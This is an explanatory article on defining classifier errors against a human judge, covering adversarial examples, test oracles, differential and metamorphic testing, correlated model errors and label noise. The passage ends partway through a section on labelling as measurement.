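# When a neural network disagrees with human perception: erroneous behaviour defined against a human judge

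## The definition and the terms it uses

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, called classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Many classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and people have usually given each example a class, called its label. Testing the trained network requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones on inputs not used in training. A common approach is to compare the network with a person and count it as the network's error if the two rank different classes first.

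Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) define this idea formally in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. Their survey, revised in 2020, covers 202 papers on verifying, testing, attacking and explaining neural networks.

### Class scores and argmax

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image, the input list holds the brightness of every pixel, scaled between 0 and 1. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, then adds up the products and a constant. It typically replaces a negative total with zero before passing the result on. The last layer has one unit per class, and the values of these units are the class scores. Many networks rescale the scores to be positive and sum to 1, which is why people often read a score of 0.5 for "dog" as a 50% probability.

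The program turns the scores into an answer by taking the argmax, which is the position of the largest number in the list. The argmax of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is 2, because the second number, 0.5, is the largest. If the second class is "dog", the network's answer is "dog".

Argmax discards the margin between classes, so a class that scores slightly higher than the rest produces the same answer as one that scores far higher. It also names a class for every input, even a photograph of a teapot given to a network whose only classes are cat, dog and fox. An ordinary classifier has no output for rejecting an input, but some designs add one. *WisdomNet* (2026), for instance, describes a network with an extra "reject" output unit, so that a hard case can go to a human expert.

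### Erroneous behaviour

Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides if a program's output is correct. The term dates from work by William Howden in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues. For many programs, a good oracle is hard to find. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the easy case with a function that checks for leap years. A tester can justify expecting "false" for 1900 by citing the written rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. Nobody has written a comparable rule for deciding which arrangements of pixels are dogs. Barr and colleagues observe that when no specification exists, a human is the last source of a verdict.

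Huang and colleagues therefore build a person into the definition. Let $f$ be a trained network that takes an input $x$ and returns one score per class, with $f_j(x)$ the score for class $j$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a "human decision oracle", or human judge, which takes the same input and also returns one score per class. For a legitimate input $x$, the network shows an erroneous behaviour when

$$\arg\max_j f_j(x) \neq \arg\max_j \mathcal{H}_j(x).$$

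The definition means that the class the network ranks first is not the class the human judge ranks first. In the paper's words, the network and a human user "have different perception" of the input.

$\mathcal{H}$ is an idealisation, because no one has a function that returns a person's scores for every possible image. In practice, a single expert, a group of annotators or a dataset label stands in for it.

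Two made-up cases with three classes show what the inequality picks up.

| Case | Scores from | Cat | Dog | Fox | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Network | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Dog |
| A | Human judge | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Fox |
| B | Network | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Cat |
| B | Human judge | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Cat |

Case A is an error under the definition because the top classes differ ("dog" and "fox"). Case B is not an error because both lists put "cat" first, even though the human judge is almost certain of a cat and the network's scores are close to a three-way tie. Yet the two lists are much closer in case A, where the differences summed over all classes total 0.4, compared with 1.28 in case B.

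*Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2020), which shares two authors with the survey, later changed that by counting a network as undecided unless its top score leads the runner-up by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.05, the network in case B is undecided, because "cat" leads by only 0.01. If the image is a slightly altered version of one for which the network and the person both clearly chose "cat", the case becomes a fault, which the paper calls an "uncertainty example". The paper counts this as a fault for a practical reason. If a car hands control back to its driver whenever its network is undecided, a driver who finds the scene clear may assume that the car can cope and stop paying attention just as the car is about to hand over.

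### Adversarial examples

The definition of erroneous behaviour concerns one input at a time. Huang and colleagues follow it with a definition of the adversarial example, which concerns a pair. Start with a legitimate input $x$ on which the network and the human judge agree. Write $n(x)$ for the class that the network ranks first and $h(x)$ for the class that the human judge ranks first, so that here $n(x) = h(x)$. An adversarial example is a second input $\hat{x}$ such that

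$$h(\hat{x}) = h(x), \qquad \lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_p \le d, \qquad n(\hat{x}) \neq n(x).$$

The second input has to meet all of these conditions:

- The human judge gives $\hat{x}$ the same class as $x$. If $x$ was a cat to the person, so is $\hat{x}$.
- The two inputs lie within a distance $d$ of each other. The subscript $p$ selects the way of measuring. With $p = 1$ the distance is the sum of the changes to all the pixels, and with $p = 2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.
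- The network gives $\hat{x}$ a different class from $x$.

The network and the person therefore disagree about $\hat{x}$. They both gave $x$ the same class, and the person also gives that class to $\hat{x}$, but the network does not. So an adversarial example is an erroneous behaviour produced by a small change to an input on which the two agree, provided that $\hat{x}$ is itself a legitimate input. The formula does not require this, and the word "legitimate" applies only to $x$.

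The network can also make an error by keeping its answer when the person's changes. If an altered image of a cat looks like a fox to the person but the network still answers "cat", the image is an invariance example. It fails the conditions above but still satisfies the definition of erroneous behaviour.

The formula does not mention an attacker. Huang and colleagues say that they keep the name "adversarial example" for historical reasons, and that it covers a mismatch between human and network decisions that need not involve an adversary. A smudge on a lens could cause such a mismatch. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term differently in its guide to attacks on machine learning. It defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, without referring to a human judge. The surrounding text describes the input as similar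 to the original, with the prediction altered to suit the attacker.

### Who the judge is in the survey's own examples

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four applications, and the human judge is a different thing in each.

In the first, a change invisible to people turns a diagnosis of "malignant tumour" into "benign tumour" on an fMRI scan. The judge is a medical expert. The cited paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018), attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, not fMRI scans, and took its labels from public datasets.

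The second is a red traffic light that the network classifies as green. Here the survey approximates the human judge by assuming that two images a very small distance apart are the same, so no person is involved.

In the third example, a network that steers a car outputs "turn left" instead of "turn right" once rain appears in the image. The judge is a human driver, to whom rain plainly should not change the direction of the turn. But the cited experiment, *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), did not ask any drivers. It used a second neural network to make clear-weather road footage look rainy or snowy, then ran three steering networks on both versions. It found thousands of inconsistencies, defined as cases where a network's two steering angles differed by more than a set tolerance. Each network was thus compared with its own answer in good weather, which could itself have been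 wrong. The argmax definition also does not strictly apply, because a steering angle is a single number and there are no class scores to rank.

The last example is a medical record in which a few misspellings flip the result from "positive" to "negative". The survey names no judge for it, but the researchers it cites did consult people. *HotFlip* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants classified texts before and after small spelling changes, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. This is decent evidence that the changes rarely altered the meaning for a reader. But the median participant also got about one unaltered text in eight "wrong", which raises the question of what the participants were wrong about.

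### What the definition leaves open

**Whose judgement counts.** $\mathcal{H}$ is a function, so it returns exactly one list of scores for each input, but real judges vary. Finlayson and colleagues note that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks. A radiologist and a passer-by would disagree more. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defence of an oracle's verdict. For most image classifiers, the answer is a stored label. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) points out that such labels record what people perceived rather than a verified truth. Engineers call these labels "ground truth", but the international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines ground truth as the value attached to a labelled item and warns that it need not match the real-world value.

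**What the human scores measure.** People asked to classify a picture normally name one class rather than score every class, so the human scores could be one person's degrees of confidence or the shares of a crowd that chose each class. *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) used crowd shares from an earlier study, in which 2,571 people made 511,400 classifications of 10,000 small images, about 50 per image. If the human scores in case A were shares of 50 people, then 5 chose "cat", 20 chose "dog" and 25 chose "fox", so 20 people made the same error as the network. If the scores were one hesitant expert's confidence, nobody chose "dog". The network's answer gets the same verdict under the definition either way. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing human scores with a judge that returns a single label, or a zero for "cannot decide".

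**Legitimate inputs.** Almost every possible list of pixel values is meaningless static, and a disagreement between network and person about static would be of little interest. The word "legitimate" is meant to exclude such inputs, but Huang and colleagues give no test for it. Unrealistic images raise the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues complained that an earlier tool for testing self-driving software imitated rain by drawing lines over the picture and fog by dimming it and mixing in something like smoke. When a network fails on an image like that, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

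The definition does not measure how serious a mistake is, because the inequality either holds or does not. Calling a dog an airplane counts the same as confusing two breeds of dog, if the breeds are separate classes. Olmo and colleagues object that the usual training procedure also penalises all misclassifications equally, and they asked 50 people to rate how reasonable each possible confusion between ten classes would be. The definition also ignores the direction of an error, which would matter to a patient whose cancer went undetected. In the survey's text, a malignant tumour is classified as benign and a red traffic light as green, while the caption of the accompanying figure reverses both errors.

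### Four views of a disagreement

Even if all these points were settled, it would still be unclear why a mismatch with a person should count as the network's mistake. Barr and colleagues touch on this question when they define an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer but which testers can almost never know. They then allow that one might, philosophically, treat human judges as correct, which would make correctness a matter of human assessment. Research on human and machine classification contains at least two positions besides these.

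- People set the standard: a picture shows a dog because people would call it a dog, so a network that disagrees with them is wrong by definition.
- People estimate a truth that does not depend on them: a tumour is malignant or benign whatever the radiologist concludes, so the human answer is evidence and may itself be the mistake.
- People have no single answer: on many inputs careful judges differ, and a definition that keeps only the top-ranked class hides this.
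- A network may classify differently without being mistaken: it may sort inputs by real patterns that people do not notice or use, and then "different perception" describes the mismatch better than "erroneous" does.

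## The view that people set the standard

The argument for this view starts from the purpose of classes. People group certain objects as chairs because they want something to sit on, and any definition in terms of legs, backs or materials leaves out some chairs and includes some things that are not chairs. A red octagon is a stop sign because road authorities and drivers treat it as one. No measurement could show that everybody has always been wrong about which things are chairs. The only task of a program that sorts photographs into such classes is therefore to put each photograph where people would put it. If it puts one somewhere else, it has failed, however good the pattern it found.

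The way engineers build classifiers supports this view. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, point out that a tester can decide what an ordinary program should output after it is written, whereas training on labelled examples cannot begin until somebody has supplied the right answers. The labels therefore serve as the specification. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, make the stronger claim that the goal of machine learning is to approximate an oracle, the process that generates the true labels, and that for images this oracle is often a group of human annotators.

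One objection to this view is that it makes people infallible. *Adversarial Gain* cites a version from Elsayed and colleagues, who argue that no image can be an adversarial example for a human if human perception is part of the definition, even though altered images do seem to mislead people under some constrained conditions. A defender can reply that the standard is what people would call the image after a proper look, which a hurried glance can get wrong, but then someone has to decide what counts as a proper look.

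### The formal version

Wang and colleagues compare a predictor $f_1$, the trained network, with an oracle $f_2$, the human judge. Both take an input and return a class, and both work in two steps:

$$f_1 = c_1 \circ g_1, \qquad f_2 = c_2 \circ g_2.$$

The first step, $g$, extracts features by turning the raw input into a more informative list of numbers. The second step, $c$, applies a simple rule to that list, such as a weighted sum with a cut-off. In a neural network, $g_1$ is every layer except the last. For people, Wang and colleagues draw on a common account in neuroscience, in which successive areas of the visual brain convert what the eye receives into new representations until a simple decision is enough.

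Because the network and the person extract different features, they also have different measures of how alike two inputs are. Write $d_1$ for distance between the network's features and $d_2$ for distance between the person's. Someone reading a handwritten zero ignores the background pixels, so changing them leaves $d_2$ at zero. An adversarial example for $x$ is then an input $x'$ with

$$f_1(x)\neq f_1(x'), \qquad d_2(g_2(x),g_2(x'))<\delta_2, \qquad f_2(x)=f_2(x').$$

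The definition by Huang and colleagues has the same shape, except that it measures closeness in pixels, which at best approximates $d_2$.

A network is "strong-robust" if, for almost all pairs of inputs,

$$P\big(f_1(x)=f_1(x') \,\big|\, A\big) > 1-\eta,$$

where $A$ is the condition that the person finds the two inputs nearly alike (closer than $\delta_2$) and gives them one class, and $\eta$ is a small number. When $A$ holds, the network almost always gives them one class as well. It need not be the right class. A program that answers "cat" to everything is strong-robust, and so the property offers no protection against invariance examples, where the person's answer changes and the network's does not.

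### How one extra feature does the damage

Suppose people tell cats from dogs by shape alone, with a score $s$ that is positive for cats and negative for dogs. A network adds a background colour score $b$ to $s$ and answers "cat" when $s+b>0$. In ordinary photographs the two scores rise and fall together, so the network gets every test photograph right. If someone repaints the background of a cat photograph with $s=1$ and $b=1$ so that $b=-2$, the total falls from 2 to $-1$ and the network answers "dog". The shape has not changed, so for a person the distance between the two photographs is zero.

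Wang and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that a network is strong-robust if and only if inputs that are close for the person are always close for the network. The condition fails when the network uses features that the person does not. The table lists the four combinations they derive.

| Features the network uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the person's | Yes | Yes |
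| All of the person's, plus others | No | Yes |
| Only some of the person's | Yes | No |
| Some of the person's, plus others | No | No |

The second row matters most in practice, because high accuracy on ordinary inputs does not reveal the weakness. Wang and colleagues mention spam filters that read words in a font too small for the recipient to see. They also cite an attack that evaded two detectors of malicious PDFs every time. Those detectors used superficial features, such as whether the file had a long comment section.

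The theorem is too strong, however. The "only if" half of its proof assumes that two inputs far apart in the network's feature space must get different classes, but two photographs can be far apart and both lie well inside "cat". A network could also extract the background colour and then give it no weight, and the program that always answers "cat" is robust whatever it extracts. A narrower result still holds. An extra feature destroys strong-robustness if the final decision depends on it and somebody can shift it enough to change the answer without altering the features the person uses. If $b$ could never fall below $-0.9$, the cat with $s=1$ would be safe, though a less typical cat with $s=0.5$ would not.

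Wang and colleagues make a more serious assumption, that the oracle is "noise-free", meaning it always gives the same input the same class. They leave noisy oracles to future work. People disagree with each other and change their minds, so $f_2(x)=f_2(x')$ can fail even for two copies of one photograph. Whether a feature is unnecessary also depends on the choice of $f_2$. A radiologist can use a faint texture that means nothing to a passer-by, so the same network could be strong-robust judged against the radiologist and fragile judged against the passer-by.

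### Which person

If classes exist for human purposes, the natural judges of what belongs in a class are the people whose purposes it serves. For chairs, that means nearly everybody, so a crowd of annotators is a reasonable sample. For classes drawn up by a trade or profession, the natural judges are its members.

ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs labelled by crowd workers online, mixes the two. Liem and Panichella note that more than 100 of the 1,000 classes in its standard benchmark are kinds of dog. Breeders and kennel clubs care about the line between a miniature and a standard poodle. A crowd worker who has never thought about it is guessing what a breeder would say, so the crowd is not setting the standard for that distinction. The benchmark also has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and the four networks that Liem and Panichella ran answered "notebook" for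 images labelled "laptop" 114 times in total. People use the words interchangeably, so it is hard to see whose classification those answers violated.

Specialists can solve the poodle problem, but they are scarce, and they also disagree with one another, as Finlayson and colleagues observed of radiologists. Sometimes even an expert cannot give a confident answer. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) remark in *DeepXplore* that a security professional will struggle to say whether a program file is malicious without running it. But if the professional has to run the file to find out, the file's behaviour determines the answer and the professional only reports it.

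In *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022) needed people to judge whether a network had relied on the same parts of two pictures. They recruited 15 doctoral students with experience of neural networks and trained each of them for about half an hour. They hid check questions among the real ones, such as a pair of identical pictures, and would have excluded anyone who got fewer than 95% of these right, but everyone passed. Agreement was 0.756 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 or less is what random answers would give.

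That is good agreement, but it may not be due to the training. A second group, ten students from mixed backgrounds who saw each pair for only two seconds, reached 0.762, although the different conditions make the comparison imperfect. One participant who worked on computer vision also said he looked for special textures, such as marks on a bird's plumage, because he knew that networks depend on them. A team chosen for its knowledge of networks can therefore build the networks' reliance on such textures into the standard used to judge them.

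The last option is to accept a label only when enough people agree on it. In case A, half of the crowd of 50 chose "fox". If the most popular answer wins, the label is "fox" and a network that answers "dog" has erred. If a label needs more than half the votes, there is no label and so no error. A threshold brings the judge closer to the theory's noise-free oracle, but it does this by removing images on which people's answers vary. The error rate is then measured on the easier images, and changing the threshold can change that rate even though the network stays the same.

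### Why people cannot judge every test

In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether a test has passed. A classifier's dataset comes with answers, but Liem and Panichella point out that the problem remains for inputs from outside the dataset. Many developers now skip the dataset. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) observes that a team building on a ready-made language model may have no labelled data for training, and so usually has none for testing.

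People judge inputs slowly. The trained students each answered about 500 questions in two and a half hours, or 200 an hour. Pei and colleagues built a program that produces roughly one suspicious input per second on a laptop, or 3,600 an hour, so judging them as fast as one laptop produces them would take about 18 students. Terragni thinks real confidence in a language model often requires millions of inputs. At the students' pace, one person would need 5,000 hours to judge a million.

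Testers therefore use substitutes for the human judge. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) lists several, including measures of a network's uncertainty and alarms for inputs that a second network trained on the same data reconstructs poorly. With two others, testers try to recover the judge's verdict itself by comparing networks with one another or a network with itself.

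### Comparing several networks

If three networks do the same task and one of them gives a different answer from the others, at least one of the three is wrong, provided that there is only one right answer. Nobody has to know what it is. DeepXplore, the program by Pei and colleagues, searches for such inputs. It starts from an unlabelled input that all the networks place in the same class $c$ and picks one network $j$ at random. It then changes the input in small steps so as to increase

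$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c],$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the score that network $k$ gives to class $c$ and $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between the two terms. The steps keep the other networks at $c$ while they push network $j$ away from it. A further term favours inputs that activate units which earlier tests left idle. The program allows only changes of a realistic kind, such as a darker picture or small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens.

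Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks in groups of three, using a method that involves no human judge. For each of the three ImageNet classifiers, 2,000 starting photographs yielded between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements. In one driving scene, a network steered left on the original image but right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The researchers also labelled the new inputs by majority vote among the networks and used them for further training. This raised the accuracy of three digit-reading networks by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding other examples did.

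The method cannot detect an error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem, because engineers construct and train most networks independently and "the odds of all of them making the same mistake is low". The networks in their own test groups were not very independent. For example, the three steering networks were variants of one design that they trained on the same footage. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, saw the method pass wrong answers that all the networks gave and flag some correct ones. They add that the same experts may have built all the available networks and made the same errors each time.

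In Liem and Panichella's study, each of four ImageNet networks had the labelled class among its top five predictions for more than 90% of the 50,000 images. If the misses were independent, all four networks would be expected to miss together on fewer than 0.01% of the images, or fewer than five. They missed together on 2,269. Some of these misses came from problems with the labels or image processing. All four networks classified a picture labelled "bucket" as "baseball" with full confidence, and the baseball is the more prominent object in it. Automatic cropping had reduced another picture, of a kneepad, to a white patch. But such problems would have to explain nearly all of the 2,269 cases for the misses to be independent.

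Wang and colleagues had already suggested why one input can mislead several networks. In their theory, networks learn many more features than a task needs, so different networks are likely to learn similar unnecessary ones, and an input that exploits these will mislead those networks at once.

Newer evidence from language models suggests the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions, where chance would produce 13%, and 60% of the time on another. More accurate models shared more errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's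 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more shared errors between models from the same developer, so choosing models from different developers may help, but perhaps only slightly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to classify claims as true or false. With one type of classifier, pairs from the same model family were both wrong on 8.4% of claims, and pairs from different families on 8.9%. With another type, the figures were 9.8% and 8.9%. Comparing two of these classifiers exposed between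 a third and two-fifths of the better one's mistakes, but missed the rest because both classifiers made them.

### Changes that should not matter

The other substitute needs only one network. A tester may not know the sine of some number $x$, but does know that $\sin(x)=\sin(\pi-x)$, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed this approach, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. For an image classifier, the rule is usually that the class must stay the same when the picture is slightly darkened, blurred or rotated. The DeepRoad test of steering networks in artificial rain was a metamorphic test. People still set the standard, but only once, when they choose the rule. A computer can then apply it to millions of inputs.

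A rule can also require the answer to change, and so can catch a network that wrongly gives the same answer. In Terragni's example, swapping two names in a sentence that states a one-way relation between them should reverse the relation the model reports.

These tests work only if the change to the input is as harmless as the tester believes. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 rules, and found violations in 18% of cases on average. When they checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In the others, a paraphrase or misspelling had altered the meaning, or the model had given two different answers that were both acceptable. Pictures seem to be easier to change without affecting the correct answer. *DILLEMA* (2025) used image-generating and language models to alter ImageNet photographs, and human assessors judged that more than 99.7%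 of the results kept their label. Both studies relied on people to judge whether the changes were harmless.

Even with a perfect rule, the method misses a network that is consistently wrong. If a network calls a dog a fox in both the bright and the dark version of a photograph, it passes. Yuan and colleagues studied a less obvious case, in which the label is right both times but is based on different parts of the picture. One network labelled a photograph "hummingbird" based on the bird's head and body. When they rotated the picture by 90 degrees, the network gave the same label, but based it on a flower whose outline resembled a hovering bird. Another network correctly identified a thimble from the thimble itself, but relied on the thumb when the contrast was slightly lower.

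To find such cases, Yuan and colleagues estimated how much each pixel had contributed to the answer and grouped the important pixels into regions. They then measured the overlap between the regions for the original and the altered picture, as the area in common divided by the total area covered. They checked the regions by showing the networks only these parts of the picture, and the answer stayed the same at least 95% of the time. About 1.5% of altered pictures changed the network's answer. Of the rest, 20% to 30% had an overlap below 0.2, the level at which nearly all the students agreed that the network was using different parts of the picture. By this count, the ordinary check misses at least 13 times as many faults as it finds.

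Whether these shifts of region are faults is open to dispute. Yuan and colleagues call them hidden defects and expect a network that mistakes a flower for a hummingbird to mislabel other pictures later. This is plausible, but their figures measure only the shifts, not later mistakes. Under the definition by Huang and colleagues, no error has occurred, because the network and the person both rank "hummingbird" first. The definition makes people the standard for the answer but does not cover the reasons for it.

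## The view that people estimate a truth that does not depend on them

Whether a tumour is malignant or a program file does harm when run does not depend on anyone's opinion. For classes like these, a human judge's label is usually good evidence of the correct answer, but it can be wrong.

This is awkward for the definition by Huang and colleagues, whose human judge for tumours is a medical expert. If a network detects a cancer that the expert missed, the two rank different classes first, and the definition counts this as an error by the network. If the network misses exactly the cancers that the expert misses, it has no errors. Under this definition, no network could be more accurate than its judge, although doing better than people is one of the main reasons to build a medical classifier.

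Wang and colleagues treat human annotators as the oracle for images but describe a different oracle for PDF files. The researchers who evaded the two PDF detectors checked that their altered files were still malicious by opening each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and comparing its behaviour with that of the original file. This test does not rely on anyone's perception. According to Wang and colleagues, people use learned classifiers to detect malicious PDFs only because the sandbox is slow and resource-intensive.

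### How often the network is right in a disagreement

Suppose a task has two classes and a fact settles which one is correct for each input. People are wrong on 11% of inputs and a network on 5%. Their mistakes are independent, so the network is equally likely to err whether people are right or wrong.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 84.55% | 4.45% |
| People wrong | 10.45% | 0.55% |

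The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 10.45% + 4.45% = 14.9% of inputs. The network is right in about 70% (10.45/14.9) of these cases. A tester who treats the human answer as correct would report an error rate of 14.9%, about three times the real one. The tester would also miss the 0.55% of inputs on which both are wrong, because with two classes they give the same wrong answer.

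We cannot tell from the disagreement rate alone whether people or the network are wrong. If people were wrong on 5% of inputs and the network on 11%, they would disagree on 14.9% of inputs, and the network would be right in 30% of those disagreements.

Independence is a strong assumption, since networks usually learn from human labels and may pick up the same mistakes. But with two classes and these error rates, the network is right in at least 69% of disagreements even without independence, only slightly below the 70% found by assuming it. The minimum occurs if the network and the people never err on the same input. They would then disagree on 16% of inputs, and the network would be right in 11/16 of those cases. If people also got wrong every input that the network got wrong, the two would disagree on only 6% of inputs, and the network would be right every time. The error rates themselves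 are hard to find, because measuring them takes some source of truth other than the people whose accuracy is in question.

### Labelling error and the Bayes error

Huang and colleagues mention human mistakes but set labelling error aside on the ground that it is part of the Bayes error, which no classifier can reduce. Their survey instead concerns the gap between a trained network and the best network of the same design.

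The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a task. Imagine that 80% of the patients whose scans look a certain way have a malignant tumour. A program that sees only the scan must give all of them the same answer. The best it can do is to answer "malignant", which is wrong for 20% of them. The average of these unavoidable errors over all scans is the Bayes error. For two classes,

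$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\}\big],$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ belongs to the first class. It is zero when the classes do not overlap. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, expect it to be higher for medical images than for ordinary photographs.

Whether labelling error belongs in this minimum depends on what the classifier is meant to predict. If the target is the recorded label, an annotator's random slip does belong there, because no classifier can foresee it. Such slips are also fairly harmless. Suppose that annotators record the wrong one of two classes with the same probability $\delta$ for every input, and write $\tilde\eta(x)$ for the probability that the recorded label is the first class. Then

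$$\tilde\eta(x)-\tfrac12=(1-2\delta)\left(\eta(x)-\tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $\delta$ is below one half, $\tilde\eta$ and $\eta$ lie on the same side of one half, so the best prediction of the label is also the best prediction of the truth. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call this property "immunity" in *Label Noise*. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives the same limit of one half.

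Random human mistakes do not change the ranking of networks either. If every input has one true class and the network's true error rate is $e$, its measured error rate is $\delta+(1-2\delta)e$. With $\delta=0.11$ and $e=0.05$ this gives 14.9% again, and a network with a lower $e$ always has a lower measured error rate. The survey's reason for ignoring labelling error is therefore sound for comparing networks if the error is random, but not for judging a single disagreement, which is what the definition of erroneous behaviour concerns. In the worked example the human mistakes were random, yet people were at fault in seven disagreements out of ten.

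### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) stress in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* that real labelling mistakes tend to cluster on particular inputs. In one example, they lowered the contrast of a dog photograph until the fur and snout disappeared and the silhouette resembled a black cat. In another, they added noise to a handwritten 4 until its open top closed and it looked like a 9. Their annotators were classifiers, but a person could easily make the same mistakes.

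*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) identifies conditions under which uneven mistakes do not change the best answer. In the equation above, the best answer stays the same wherever $\delta$ is below one half, even if $\delta$ differs from input to input.

The ranking of networks is less reliable. Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of blurred pictures and no sharp ones. An error on a sharp picture always makes the network disagree with the label, but an error on a blurred picture only raises the chance of disagreement from 40% to 60%. If a network is wrong on 4% of all pictures, all of them blurred, its mistakes add 0.8 percentage points to its measured error. If another network is wrong on 2%, all of them sharp, its mistakes add 2 points, so it gets a worse score even though it is more accurate.

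When most annotators make the same mistake, the best prediction of their labels is no longer the truth. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines systematic error as a consistent and predictable departure from what the labels are meant to capture. If radiologists nearly always call one rare type of malignant tumour benign, the best classifier for predicting their labels will do the same. The mistake adds almost nothing to the Bayes error calculated from the labels, because the labels are nearly unanimous. If the target is the truth, the error can be reduced, since a network trained on biopsy results could learn to avoid it. The survey's reason for ignoring labelling error therefore fails whether the target is the labels or the truth.

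Asking more people helps only with random mistakes. If five people are each wrong 11% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 1% of the time, but if five radiologists are each wrong 80% of the time on the rare tumour, their majority is wrong 94% of the time. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) gives two conditions for more annotators to help. They must err independently, and their errors must come from inattention rather than from anything in the content. The second condition fails when a dog looks like a cat, because the image itself causes the error.

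Better training methods cannot fully make up for misleading labels. Im and Grigas (2023) conclude in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that learning from such labels alone is impossible without some clean examples or strong assumptions. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the labels may mislead on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs in a two-class task, no training method can guarantee an error rate less than $\varepsilon/2$ above the Bayes error, however much data it uses, and guessing at random on those inputs would do as well. They also prove that ignoring the noise comes close to the best possible guarantee.

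There is direct evidence that a network's error rate can be lower than human labelling error. Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, by averaging across images the share of people who chose the less popular of two classes. They used the crowd's classifications of 10,000 small images that Olmo and colleagues had also used, after merging the ten classes into two. A Vision Transformer network had an error rate below the estimated minimum, which would be impossible if the estimate were right. The researchers first suspected that the network had been fitted too closely to the test images, but its error was still below the estimate on a fresh test set.

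The more likely explanation is that the two sets of labels were collected differently. The original labels started as the search terms used to find the full-size photographs, and people then removed mismatches. The crowd had to classify versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which caused some of its uncertainty. When Ishida and colleagues drew the test labels at random from the crowd's votes, the network's error rose to the estimated minimum or slightly above it. The minimum therefore applied to one way of collecting labels and was not a limit on how well the classes can be told apart.

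Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, treated the crowd's votes as measurements that needed correcting. They merged the classes into animals and vehicles, a task on which the network's error was 0.05%, or 5 images in 10,000. They then used the original labels to rescale the crowd's vote shares, keeping the images in the same order from least to most likely to be an animal. This brought the estimate of the optimal error down to a far more plausible level. The method's proven guarantee holds only if the crowd has the order right, apart from random noise. The method also needs labels that are more trustworthy than the crowd's, and here those also came partly from people.

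### Labelling as measurement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn the comparison with an instrument into a statistical model. They adapt it from survey research and psychological testing, where researchers have long separated a person's answer from the quantity it is meant to reveal. If annotator $i$ labels item $j$ on occasion $t$, the label is

$$Y_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}.$$

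Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, which nobody observes directly. The other terms are sources of error:

- $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, such as poor resolution or an ambiguous sentence, which affects every annotator.
- $\rho_i$ is a lasting tendency of the annotator, such as a lack of medical training.
- $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a passing influence, such as tiredness, that can make one person label the same item differently on two days.

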